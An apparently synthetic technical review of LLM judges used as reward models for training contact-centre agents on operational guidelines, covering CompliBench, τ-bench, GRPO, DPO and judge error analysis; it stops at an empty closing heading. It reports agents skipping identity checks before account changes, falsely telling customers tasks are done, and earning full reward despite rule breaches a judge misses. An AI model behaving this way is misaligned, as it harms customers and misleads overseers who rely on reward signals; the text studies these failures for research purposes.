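# Fine-Tuned LLM Judges as Reward Models for Training Agents to Follow Operational Guidelines

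## What does it mean to reward an agent for following operational guidelines?

An operational guideline is a written rule that an organisation sets for how its agents must act, such as when to transfer a caller, which identity checks to run, or what to confirm before cancelling a booking. Research papers often call it a policy. Companies increasingly give such rules to AI agents, which are language models that talk with customers and use software tools to look up or change records. These agents do not reliably follow the rules. One possible remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A second language model, the judge, can provide the score. It reads the dialogue and the guidelines and assesses whether the agent complied.

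*COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges of this kind, gives an example from a simulated airline contact centre. A caller whose wheelchair has arrived damaged asks how to report it and get a claim processed. Under the airline's guideline, the agent must "transfer to a human agent or claims workflow" when a caller reports a damaged or lost mobility aid and asks about compensation. The agent apologises, offers to file the claim itself, and then takes the damage report, the list of evidence and the caller's details. It never transfers the call, so the correct verdict is a violation.

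GPT-5, acting as judge, wrongly labeled this as compliant because the agent had started a claims workflow. The error is understandable, since the caller may well have been happy and compliance depends entirely on the verb "transfer". Yang and colleagues know the right label because they deliberately caused the violation by giving the simulated agent an altered version of the rule.

Yang and colleagues sort guidelines into three kinds, and the wheelchair call has elements of each. Universal rules apply throughout a conversation, such as a rule to show empathy, which the agent's apology satisfied. Workflow guidelines set out ordered steps for one customer request, such as booking a new flight. A claims intake that moves from damage report to evidence to contact details has the same structure. Condition guidelines pair a trigger with an action, as the transfer rule does, although Yang and colleagues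 do not label it. A single turn can therefore satisfy one guideline and break another, so their judges must return both the guideline that governs each agent turn and a 0 or 1 for whether the turn violates it.

### Why the final outcome is not enough

A cheaper reward would be to check whether the customer's problem got solved. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used test on that principle. A language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has database tools and a document of rules. The reward is a product of two checks,

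$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}} \in \{0, 1\},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. In one retail task the customer wants to return a water bottle. The agent passes if that return is the only change to the database and the figures 54.04 and 41.64 appear somewhere in its replies.

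Checking the final database catches some rule-breaking. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the rules permit only one outcome, and an agent that grants an ineligible refund ends with the wrong database and scores zero. But the check misses breaches that still lead to the right database. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might issue the return without asking the customer to confirm, which the shop's rules forbid, and still receive the full reward. In the wheelchair call, the agent would likewise pass a check for a claim on file.

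The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), has more kinds of checks. A task can test the database, the final state of the customer's service, the information given, natural-language statements about the conversation, or the presence of the expected tool calls. Some of these could test whether the agent followed procedure, but each task uses only a subset, and the telecom tasks use only assertions about the final state. For airline and retail, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes success as reaching the right database state and conveying the right information.

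*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) distinguishes forbidden actions from omitted procedure, such as a skipped identity check or a missing confirmation. In its analysis of the τ²-bench rules, procedural requirements account for 67.4% of the rules in airline, 98.0% in telecom and practically all in retail. Requirements that fix an order of steps are common only in telecom, at 54.0%, against under 5% in the other two domains. Most of the written rules therefore concern how the agent reaches the outcome, and the final state of the database holds little evidence of whether the agent followed them.

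*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used GPT-5 to check τ-bench dialogues that had earned full reward and found violations in 27% to 78% of them, depending on the agent. Manual review of all 131 such cases in the airline domain confirmed about 94% to 95%. When only successes without violations were counted, Mistral-Large-3's score in retail fell from 68% to 16%, below that of Kimi-K2-Thinking, which it had beaten on the ordinary score. However, the violations counted include invented prices, misread requests and unanswered questions as well as broken guidelines. Actions that broke the airline's rules made up between 24% and 35% of the errors in the reviewed cases.

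*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) found an even higher share, with at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 perfect-reward dialogues by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 83%. This evidence is weaker because 449 of the 723 violations logged for that model were the agent writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the rules prohibit but few customers would mind. Serious violations were rarer, but in 7 instances o4-mini went ahead with account changes without verifying the customer's identity. Neither percentage is a rate of serious misconduct, and newer agents may do better on both, but the scoring would miss the same breaches in any agent.

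Outcome checks can also miss attempted breaches. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes an agent that tried to book a flight that did not exist on the requested date. The system refused the call, so the database did not change and the task earned full reward. Outcome checks are better at catching the opposite failure, in which the agent tells the customer that the job is done when it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success.

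### Judges and reward models

A reward model turns an agent's output into a number that training can use. The older design is the scalar reward model, which returns the number and nothing else. It usually learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, under the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that the preference depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big),$$

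where $\sigma$ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Add ten points to every response to a given prompt and the formula gives the same probabilities. A score such as −14.5 therefore means something only beside the scores of other responses to the same prompt, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, point out.

A scalar model might give the wheelchair turn a score of −1.3. That number does not identify the transfer rule or clearly show whether the turn complied. Yang and colleagues used the sign of the score to decide compliance when they tested such models on their dialogues. This assumes that zero separates compliant turns from noncompliant ones, which training on preference pairs does not by itself ensure.

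A generative reward model is a judge whose written verdict becomes the reward. On the wheelchair turn a good one would write that the caller reported a damaged mobility aid, that the guideline requires a transfer and that none took place, and would then answer No to the question whether the agent complied. The simplest conversion is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Wang and colleagues use the model's confidence as well:

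$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}).$$

A judge that assigns 90% probability to No and 10% to Yes gives a reward of about −2.2. A reward of 0 means that the judge considers Yes and No equally likely.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model that reads the same stated principle but answers in a single token, with no reasoning first. It took less than 0.1 seconds per task, compared with more than 10 for the generative version, and scored higher on their test of adherence to stated principles (91.6 against 83.8). They class it as a scalar model, so a scalar reward model can also use a written rule. However, their principles were qualities such as clarity or absence of repetition, which a judge can assess without tracking what happened many turns earlier.

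### Two ways to train on a verdict

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has the agent attempt the same prompt several times. Each complete attempt is a rollout. In a service dialogue a rollout includes every message and tool call the agent makes while talking to a simulated customer. If the rewards in a group of $G$ rollouts have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, a rollout $i$ that earns reward $r_i$ has the advantage

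$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}.$$

Training then raises the probability of tokens the agent wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in rollouts with a negative advantage. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, and a penalty grows as the agent drifts from a frozen copy of its starting model.

Suppose the agent attempts the wheelchair call eight times, transferring the caller in two rollouts and handling the claim itself in six. A correct judge gives 1 to the two transfers and 0 to the rest. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each transfer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each self-handled claim gets −0.58. If the judge repeats GPT-5's mistake and passes two of the six self-handled claims, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and those two rollouts get an advantage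 of +1, the same as the transfers. If the judge makes the mistake on all six, every rollout gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing about the transfer rule from the group.

GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, so a judge that marks every rollout two points too low does no harm. Errors matter when they favour some rollouts over others. It also doesn't matter that the scalar reward model's scores have no fixed zero, since GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt. However, the basic version of the method gives all the agent's tokens in a rollout the same advantage. When a single breach pulls a long dialogue's score below the group mean, training makes all the agent's turns in it less likely, including the correct ones.

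Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues (2023), does without a separate reward model. It needs a fixed set of pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a better response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, and it minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

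averaged over the pairs. Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of a response under the agent in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it under a frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in those probabilities. With the wheelchair call, $x$ is the dialogue up to the caller's report, $y_w$ is a transfer and $y_l$ is the offer to file the claim. At the start the agent and its copy agree, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the transfer and halves that of the offer, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.626.

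In DPO, the judge can pick the better response in each pair before training begins, so its mistakes are limited to those pairs. In GRPO, it scores new responses from the agent throughout training, which gives the agent many more chances to come across a mistake that raises its reward.

### History, 2022 to 2024

Using written principles in place of human raters goes back to *Constitutional AI*, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2022. A language model compared two responses under a principle from a short list, and its choices were used to train a preference model, which supplied the reward. The principles thus reached the agent through a scalar score, and the preference model did not receive them as input when it scored a new response. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained language models to judge answers to math problems by predicting Yes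 or No, with or without written reasoning first. Wang and colleagues based their log-probability reward partly on that work.

In the same year, researchers began putting rules in the judge's own prompt. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI asked an off-the-shelf language model whether a response met specific requirements, such as whether a refusal included a brief apology. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024) came closer to the present method. During reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the company's written safety specifications scored the agent's answers without seeing its private reasoning. Both papers applied OpenAI's own safety rules to chat answers. A contact centre, by contrast, has a different rulebook for each client, and the conversations in CompliBench average 16.6 turns.

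### What the method needs

Verdicts like the one on the wheelchair call work as rewards only if the judge is accurate. Otherwise, the agent may be rewarded for violations the judge misses and penalized for compliant turns it wrongly flags. Even small error rates add up over a conversation. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of compliant turns and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one turn in 58% of fully compliant 17-turn dialogues.

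The judge also has to work on rules it has not seen. Companies rewrite their guidelines, and a judge trained on an airline's transfer rules is of limited use to a hospital if each new rulebook requires new training data and more fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues test their judge on unseen business domains and offer their method as a foundation for generative reward models, but they train no agent with it. They therefore don't directly test the remaining condition, that the judge stays accurate while training optimises the agent against it. Accuracy on a fixed set of dialogues may not carry over, because training moves the agent's writing towards whatever the judge passes, whether that is a prompt transfer or a message announcing that a claims workflow has begun.

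## How is a small judge trained on synthetic violations?

Training a judge requires dialogues in which violations are labelled by turn and by rule. Real contact-centre calls rarely have these labels. Domain experts would have to check each call against the rulebook, and privacy regulations often make the calls unavailable. Yang and colleagues, from UC Santa Barbara and the contact-centre AI company Cresta, therefore generate synthetic violations. They give a simulated agent a rulebook in which some rules are wrong, have it follow them faithfully, and label the turns where it followed a wrong rule as violations.

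### From a few real rules to many rulebooks

Yang and colleagues start with guidelines from real companies. They anonymise them, merge the ones that overlap and sort them into universal, workflow and condition rules. They leave the universal rules unchanged because those differ little between businesses. For the workflows, a language model proposes 10 customer requests for each domain, such as airlines, and then writes 3 different workflows for each request, giving 30 per domain. It proposes all 10 requests at once to avoid repeating itself. The condition rules come last because each trigger has to be something that can happen during one of the workflows.

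Rules produced in bulk tend to contradict or repeat one another. Two language-model judges look for overlaps and conflicts, and another model rewrites the rules that fail. This goes on for 10 rounds, and the round with the highest pass rate supplies the final set. To find near-duplicates, the program scores every pair of workflows:

$$s(W_a, W_b) = \alpha\, \text{Sim}_{\text{emb}}(W_a, W_b) + (1-\alpha)\, \text{Sim}_{\text{LLM}}(W_a, W_b).$$

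The first term compares the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The second is a language model's rating of their similarity from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of each term. A pair that scores above 0.8 counts as a duplicate. The program then rewrites whichever workflow in the pair has more near-duplicates, or drops it if repeated rewrites don't help.

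### Turning a rule into its violation

Next, a language model writes an altered version of a condition rule, such as the airline example's wheelchair rule, which requires a transfer. The altered version either omits the required action or adds behaviour that conflicts with the rule or goes beyond it. As an illustration, an altered version that would produce the call GPT-5 misjudged might read: "Tell the caller you will file the claim now, then collect the damage report, the evidence and the contact details." For each workflow rule, the model writes several altered versions.

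When Yang and colleagues simply asked for altered rules, some versions changed only the style. The researchers now require a change that is visible in the transcript, such as a different question or a missing field. Other versions changed the agent's behaviour without breaking the original rule. For example, an agent told to provide only 2 options still complies with "provide at most 3 options". The researchers ban such versions, so an altered version of this rule would have to demand at least 4 options. If a workflow rule covers several cases, the altered version must address all of them.

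The program then assembles a rulebook for each dialogue from all the universal rules, one workflow and some of the condition rules. It replaces 30% of the workflow's rules with altered versions, and half the time it does the same to one condition rule. It never replaces a universal rule, so the training data contain no deliberate examples of an agent breaking one, such as by failing to show empathy, though a company might well want its judge to catch that.

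Three models produce the dialogue. One plays the caller and steers the conversation towards situations where the altered rules apply, for instance by reporting a damaged wheelchair. A selector decides which rule governs each turn, and the agent writes its reply under that rule. Each dialogue runs for at most 20 turns. A turn is labelled 1 if the selected rule is an altered one and 0 otherwise. Several adherence judges, built on different language models, vote on whether each reply follows the rule the agent was given, and the agent rewrites any reply that fails. The finished benchmark dialogues contain 3.7 violations on average. The judge in training reads the transcript and the original rulebook, but not the altered one.

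The label thus records which rule the agent was given, which usually, but not always, determines whether the reply broke the original rule. In one insurance dialogue, a caller who is having trouble signing a document online asks whether they can correct a mistake. The agent was given the unaltered rule, which requires five troubleshooting steps, but it explains how to make corrections and gives none of the steps. The dialogue is labeled compliant, but GPT-5 judged it a violation. Yang and colleagues defend the label, arguing that the caller wasn't asking about access problems. Their reading is sensible, but a literal reading of the rule could support GPT-5's judgment.

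### Keeping only violations that a judge misses

Many altered rules produce breaches that any judge would spot, so each altered rule must pass an adversarial filter before it enters a rulebook. The program takes a dialogue in which the agent followed the original rule and has the agent rewrite its reply under the altered one. A content judge compares the two replies to check whether the behaviour changed. A compliance judge checks whether the new reply violates the original rule. The filter keeps the altered rule only if the content judge finds a change and the compliance judge finds no violation. If no version in the batch passes, another model revises them using both judges' comments, for up to three rounds.

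A judge can miss cases like the altered wheelchair rule. The reply changes from a transfer to a long claims intake, which the judge can easily mistake for the "claims workflow" in the rule.

The filter also accepts harmless alterations. Suppose "only 2 options" gets into an altered rule despite the ban. The original reply offered three flights and the new one offers two, so the content judge reports a change. The compliance judge correctly reports no violation. The filter then keeps the rule as an especially difficult violation, and every turn written under it gets the wrong label. The only safeguard is the instruction given to the model that wrote the altered rule.

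Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the same effect in image recognition, where benchmark builders often keep the pictures that existing models get wrong. If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels before filtering, $c$ the share of wrongly labelled items that survive, and $f$ the share of all items that survive, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

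As an invented example for altered rules, suppose 5% of the examples still satisfy the original rule, and the compliance judge passes 95% of those while catching 80% of the real violations. Then $f = 0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.2375$, and $\theta$ is 20%. If the judge catches 95% of the real violations instead, $\theta$ rises to 50%. The better judge makes the filter's output worse because it passes fewer real violations, so false ones make up a larger share of what remains.

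In Guo's data, 11.1% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images had a wrong label. The rate was 28% among images that one standard classifier got wrong and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers got wrong. CompliBench uses a single compliance judge, so the 28% figure is the closer comparison, although CompliBench works with altered rules rather than photographs and its error rate before filtering is unknown. Human review after filtering may help considerably. For the ImageNet-A benchmark, people selected the clear images after a similar filter, and one annotator found wrong labels in only 10% of a sample.

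The filter also selects for rules with unclear wording. A loose reading of "Transfer to a human agent or claims workflow" would allow the agent to start the claims workflow itself, which would make GPT-5's verdict on the wheelchair call defensible. The label still reflects the better reading, but a company should clarify the rule before training a model on it.

### What the human checks establish

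A human expert reviewed the pipeline's judges on samples of 100 airline cases and agreed with the content judge on 97 and the compliance judge on 84. In a separate sample of finished replies, the expert agreed with the adherence check on 95.

When the compliance judge passes an altered rule, the filter counts that as a missed violation. For the rules that the filter keeps, if the expert agrees with the judge that there was no violation, the violation label is wrong. The 84% therefore does not mean that 16% of the violation labels are wrong.

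How bad this is depends on how many of the 100 cases the compliance judge passed, which Yang and colleagues do not report. If it passed 20, up to 16 could be genuine violations it missed, leaving only 4 false ones. If it passed 50, at least 34 would be false. Yang and colleagues warn that most cases in these samples fell into one class, so they report plain agreement instead of Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance. But plain agreement is also hard to interpret on a lopsided sample, because if 95 of 100 replies follow their rule, a judge that passes everything scores 95%.

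The check on the adherence judges gives more reassurance, but only about whether the agent followed its rulebook. It doesn't test whether an altered rule conflicts with the original, so an agent that offers two options under the "only 2" rule would pass. Yang and colleagues report no human check of the selector, which supplies the governing rule for every label, and no human checks at all for healthcare or insurance.

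A more direct test would have an expert judge some finished dialogues against the original rulebooks, then compare the expert's verdicts with the labels. Benchmark scores can't replace this check because the benchmark's dialogues come from the same pipeline as the training data. A judge that learned the pipeline's mistakes would get credit for repeating them.

### Teaching the judge to reason

Yang and colleagues fine-tune Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on only 1,400 instances, all from the airline domain. For each instance, GPT-5 is given the governing rules and violation labels and writes out the reasoning that leads to the correct answer. Supervised fine-tuning then trains Qwen3-8B to predict each token of GPT-5's text, given the dialogue and rulebook. The model goes through the data three times. The learning rate rises to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ over the first 5%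 of training, and weight decay is 0.01.

Showing GPT-5 the labels is useful because without them it marks cases like the wheelchair call as compliant, and a small judge trained on its reasoning would learn to do the same. When GPT-5 sees the labels, the small judge can learn to outperform it, and the fine-tuned judge did detect more of the labelled violations than GPT-5 in all three domains. But GPT-5 is then justifying an answer it already has, while the small judge will have to reach its verdict without seeing the label.

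In experiments on other tasks, *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a teacher model's prompt with a randomly chosen wrong one. The teacher ended up at that wrong answer 59.1% of the time, about 46 percentage points above chance. If GPT-5 behaves similarly, a mislabelled turn in CompliBench comes with a confident explanation of why a compliant reply broke the rule, and the small judge learns both the explanation and the wrong label.

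The reasoning may be poor even when the label is right. In *JPO* (2026), which is about predicting criminal judgments, a teacher that could see the correct judgment tended to state it first and then justify it. The researchers changed the prompt to make the teacher reason from the facts to the judgment. Models trained on the new explanations predicted criminal sentences better, and their predictions responded more consistently to edits to the facts of a case.

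*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. Explanations written with and without the correct label were about 92% similar in meaning. However, that comparison included only cases that the teacher also got right without the label, while CompliBench's filter selects for cases that a judge got wrong.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, avoid the problem with what they call label-blind distillation. Their teacher judges each response without seeing the label, and they discard its reasoning if the verdict disagrees with the label. This kept 73.2% of 41,388 preference pairs. The small model therefore learns only from reasoning that reached the right answer unaided. Applying this method to CompliBench would remove GPT-5's mistaken reasoning about the wheelchair, but also the wheelchair call itself and many of the other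 hard cases that the adversarial filter was built to find. One could use label-blind reasoning where GPT-5 succeeds and show it the label only where it fails. Yang and colleagues don't compare these options or test a judge trained on the labels without reasoning.

### Labels from executed tool calls

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) bases its labels on what the agent did, whereas CompliBench bases them on the instructions the agent received. The team, at AWS, trains a guard, a judge that inspects each tool call before it runs and can block it. The training data come from simulated businesses with working databases that a program can reset after every attempt. To turn a template for amount limits into a concrete rule, such as a cap of 500 dollars per transfer, the program picks a transfer tool, its amount field and a limit. The template also includes a short piece of code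 that compares the amount with the limit.

An attacker model writes a customer request meant to make the agent either break a rule or comply with all of them. Without seeing the rules, the agent proposes a call, which runs on the database, and the program records the outcome. Shang and colleagues discard calls that fail or don't match the request, and label the rest by whether the call itself breaks a rule, regardless of what the attacker intended. A successful call can still be a violation, since a database will often accept a transfer that the company's rules forbid.

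Each call gets two labels, one from a language model that reads the rule and the record, and one from the code. Of the 3,311 examples that Shang and colleagues released, the code could decide 3,036, and the two labels agreed on 94% of those. The language model passed 180 of the calls that the code marked as violations, about one in six, and flagged only 11 that the code passed. Shang and colleagues have not determined which label was right in each case, but the imbalance is a reason to be wary of labels that come only from a language model.

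The guard, built on Qwen3-14B, trains for ten rounds on fresh requests. Each round includes violations that the guard missed and compliant calls that it wrongly blocked. This favours hard cases, as CompliBench's filter does, but a missed violation counts only after the code has confirmed it. If "at most 3 options" had been a rule here, the code would have counted two options and found no violation, so the false example would have been excluded.

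Training the guard on the language model's labels cut the share of attack episodes in which a violating call got through from 19.6% to 8.2%, but raised the share of legitimate episodes with a wrongly blocked call from 3.6% to 7.5%. With the code's labels, those shares were 11.4% and 6.5% after training. Each run generated its own examples, so this comparison can't show which labels are more accurate, and Shang and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the training labels. A reviewer who couldn't see the test set's labels agreed with 98 of 100, but an earlier review had already removed the doubtful cases.

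Running the calls works well for the rules it fits, and I expect few companies to object to code that enforces a transfer limit.

 

Its limitation is that every rule in this dataset restricts the contents of a single call. The wheelchair agent failed to make a transfer, so there is no call to inspect. The same is true when an agent skips a confirmation or doesn't ask a question it should have asked. A judge has to read the conversation to find these failures.

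### Labels from changed rules

A judge trained on CompliBench's data might also do well without reading the rulebook closely. If every airline agent in the data that files a mobility claim itself breaks a rule by doing so, the judge can learn that filing such claims is always wrong. It would then misjudge agents at an airline that wants them to file the claims themselves.

Bai, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, address this problem in a guard that moderates text and images for Ant Group. They keep the content fixed and edit the rule by widening or narrowing its scope, adding an exemption, or changing what counts as evidence. They then relabel the content under the new rule, and the label may stay the same or flip in either direction. In the wheelchair call, the transcript would stay the same while the rule changed to "help the caller file the claim in this conversation", and the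 label would flip from violation to compliant, so a judge could get both versions right only by reading the rule.

Bai and colleagues also vary how the rules appear. They give the model the full rulebook, a few rules, a single irrelevant rule, or several rules merged and reworded, so it can't rely on familiar titles or a familiar order. A teacher model writes the reasoning by checking each active rule in turn and marking it as hit, not hit or not applicable, with evidence. The explanation stays in the data only if its final answer matches the label. Language models do most of this labelling and checking, so the data may still contain errors that these models share.

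On a test of 2,000 examples with changed rules, SingGuard was 74.2% accurate when it reasoned at length, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. Most of the improvement came from examples in which a new rule prohibited previously allowed content, where accuracy rose from 38% to 57%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 73.8% to 72.2%, when the change made prohibited content acceptable. SingGuard's training also included ordinary safety data and reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the edited rules alone.

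Yang and colleagues could build similar pairs from data they already have. Each of their dialogues has an original rulebook and an altered one. A turn that breaks the original rule should comply with the altered one, and the adherence judges have already checked this. Their recipe uses only the original rulebook, but training on both would show the small judge the same agent turn with opposite labels and would take little extra work.

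## How accurately do judges detect guideline violations?

Yang and colleagues give each judge three scores. The first covers compliant turns, where the judge must name the guideline that applies and say that the agent followed it. The second, the detection rate, is the share of real violations that the judge flags, even if it names the wrong guideline. The third is the share of dialogues in which the judge gets both the guideline and the verdict right on every turn.

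The test set contains 318 simulated dialogues, of which 85 are set in an airline's contact centre. Each general model judged every dialogue four times, and Yang and colleagues averaged the results. These are the airline scores:

| Judge | Compliant turns: right guideline and verdict | Violations flagged | Dialogues fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 88.59% | 88.52% | 51.47% |
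| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 44.41% | 28.18% | 1.22% |
| GPT-5 | 91.65% | 81.08% | 47.26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.71% | 90.61% | 49.09% |

The small judge's skill comes almost entirely from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B missed almost three in four violations, and Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size, got only 8.54% of the dialogues fully right. The fine-tuned judge also beat GPT-5 on whole dialogues in healthcare and insurance, which its training data did not cover. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were frontier models in early 2026, and the evidence on later models comes from other tests.

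The small judge's lead over Gemini is less secure, because it is only 2.4 points and a score near 50% on 85 dialogues has a standard error of about 5 points. The test sets may also have differed slightly. The general models' scores fit 82 dialogues judged four times each, while the small judge's 51.47% fits 175 correct judgments out of 340, or all 85 dialogues judged four times each. That difference can't reverse the order, since the small judge would still score at least 49.7% on 82 dialogues.

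None of the three scores measures the false-flag rate, the share of compliant turns that the judge wrongly calls violations. GPT-5 failed on 8.35% of compliant airline turns, but in some of those it gave the right verdict under the wrong guideline. In one insurance dialogue, for example, the agent transfers the caller and says a polite goodbye. GPT-5 correctly found no violation but cited the rule on transfers instead of the one on ending calls. Yang and colleagues manually reviewed GPT-5's errors on compliant airline turns and attributed 27 of 53 to something other than a mismatched guideline. The examples they print of those other errors are all false flags. If the reviewed errors are typical, GPT-5's false-flag rate is between 4% and 8%.

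How much a company can trust a flag also depends on how common violations are. Suppose a judge flags 88.5% of violations and 5% of compliant turns. In CompliBench, where about 22% of turns contain a violation (3.7 of 16.6 on average), 84% of its flags would be correct. If the agent broke a rule in only 2% of turns, 27% of the flags would be correct. Training that makes violations rarer would therefore increase the share of flags that are wrong, even if the judge stayed the same.

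### Off-the-shelf reward models

Yang and colleagues also tested nine existing reward models, four scalar and five generative. They scored only the models' verdicts because these models can't identify the governing guideline. Although this made the test easier, no model got more than 38% of the dialogues fully right in any domain.

Most models leaned heavily towards one verdict. On the airline dialogues, Skywork-Reward-V2 passed 89% of compliant turns but caught only 34% of violations. InternLM2's reward model caught 90% of violations but also flagged 75% of compliant turns. A model that flagged turns at random could lean either way too, but the percentage of compliant turns it passed and the percentage of violations it caught would always add up to about 100. For GLIDER, one of the generative models, the sum is 112. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, which had the most fully correct dialogues, reaches 141,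 while GPT-5 reaches 173 on the harder version of the test.

Yang and colleagues think the models do badly because they learned from preferences between single responses, which prepared them poorly for applying strict rules across a long dialogue. That is plausible, but the test may also have worsened their results. The cut-off at zero for scalar models is arbitrary, and with a higher one URM-LLaMa would have caught more violations but raised more false flags. The test also doesn't measure how well the models rank different responses to the same prompt, which GRPO would need them to do.

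The generative models, which don't depend on a cut-off, did no better. However, Yang and colleagues gave them "each assistant turn individually" along with the guidelines. If that means the input left out the earlier dialogue, including a caller's report of a damaged wheelchair, the models couldn't apply the rule about transfers.

### How GPT-5 goes wrong

Yang and colleagues reviewed 208 of GPT-5's errors on compliant turns and 256 on turns with violations across the three domains. The most common error was matching the turn to the wrong guideline, which accounted for 57.2% of the errors on compliant turns and 70.3% of those on turns with violations. This may do no harm on a compliant turn, as with the polite goodbye, but on a turn with a violation it can lead the judge to miss the violation. For example, if an agent asks for payment before confirming the flight, a judge that matches the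 turn to the payment step will pass it, because that step requires the agent to ask for payment.

GPT-5's other errors depended on whether the agent had complied. When the agent had complied, GPT-5 was often too strict. One caller asked to cancel an insurance policy "effective today", and the guideline required the agent to record a specific calendar date. The agent recorded June 15, 2024, that day's date, but GPT-5 judged it arbitrary. In another dialogue, the agent read back "this year's policy term" as the caller had put it, but GPT-5 judged that calendar dates were needed because the guideline used the phrase "exact timeframe".

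GPT-5 was often too lenient on turns with violations, most clearly in the wheelchair call, where it accepted a claims intake in place of a transfer. Errors of this kind made up 25 of the 62 missed violations that Yang and colleagues reviewed in the airline domain. In healthcare, GPT-5 more often overlooked a missing action, such as a request to upload a document. Telling the judge to be stricter might catch some of these violations, but it would probably also make the judge flag calendar dates more often.

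Breaches are harder to spot when the evidence is several turns back. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. One customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. A judge has to look back three turns to check the confirmation. In Zhang and colleagues' assessment, the system's built-in judge caught few or none of the problems that involved several turns, but did somewhat better on those visible in a single reply.

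The judge had detected many of these problems, though. In 114 of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about problems with confirmations or the cart. Its scoring form offered only intent, brand voice and personalization, so it recorded 113 of the 114 as brand voice problems. The automatic check that decided whether a conversation passed did not use those scores. The low catch rate in the title therefore results partly from a design fault. CompliBench avoids this fault by asking the judge to name a guideline from the rulebook, so the judge has a place to record a skipped confirmation.

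### One rule at a time or all at once

A company could avoid mismatched guidelines by asking the judge about one rule at a time. But judges often reach a different verdict this way. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six models on 500 chat scenarios and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Each judge answered whether a scenario $s$ broke the rules, with yes counting as 1, unsure as ½ and no as 0. Breaking any rule breaks the set, so Liao and colleagues call the judge inconsistent when

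$$Y_C(s) \neq \max_i Y_{c_i}(s),$$

where $Y_C$ is its verdict on the full set and $Y_{c_i}$ its verdict on rule $i$ alone.

In one scenario, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but not when it saw all 57 rules. Across the six models, the inconsistency rate was roughly 10% to 30% with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. The inconsistency came from changes in the verdicts on individual rules, usually towards leniency, rather than from errors in combining them. When a judge wrote out a verdict on every rule and then an overall one, the two nearly always matched.

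These results don't show which verdict was right, because the scenarios have no answer key. Some of the increase would occur even if the judge treated each rule identically in both settings. If it wrongly flagged 2% of rules at random when checking them one at a time, it would flag at least one of the 57 rules in 68% of fully compliant scenarios. The more lenient verdicts could therefore be missed violations, corrected false flags, or a mix of both.

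Liao and colleagues then trained one of the judges, Gemma-4-31B, to be more consistent. The original model judged each rule separately, and its most severe verdict became the target. They used GRPO to reward the judge when its verdict on the full set of rules matched that target. On new scenarios, inconsistency fell from 0.709 to 0.375. The judge changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set but only 3.7% of those on individual rules, so it had mostly moved towards the stricter verdicts it already gave when judging rules separately. Because the target came from the model itself, this shows greater consistency but not necessarily greater accuracy.

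Requiring a written verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency in three models but raised it in two. Rewriting the rules helped more. With two revised sets that made priorities and exemptions explicit, Gemma became consistent on about a fifth of the scenarios and became inconsistent on 4%.

The rules in this study govern chat answers, and each CompliBench dialogue comes with only one workflow and some of the condition rules. Still, a company that tests its judge on single guidelines can't assume the judge will be as accurate when given the whole rulebook.

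### When people disagree about the right verdict

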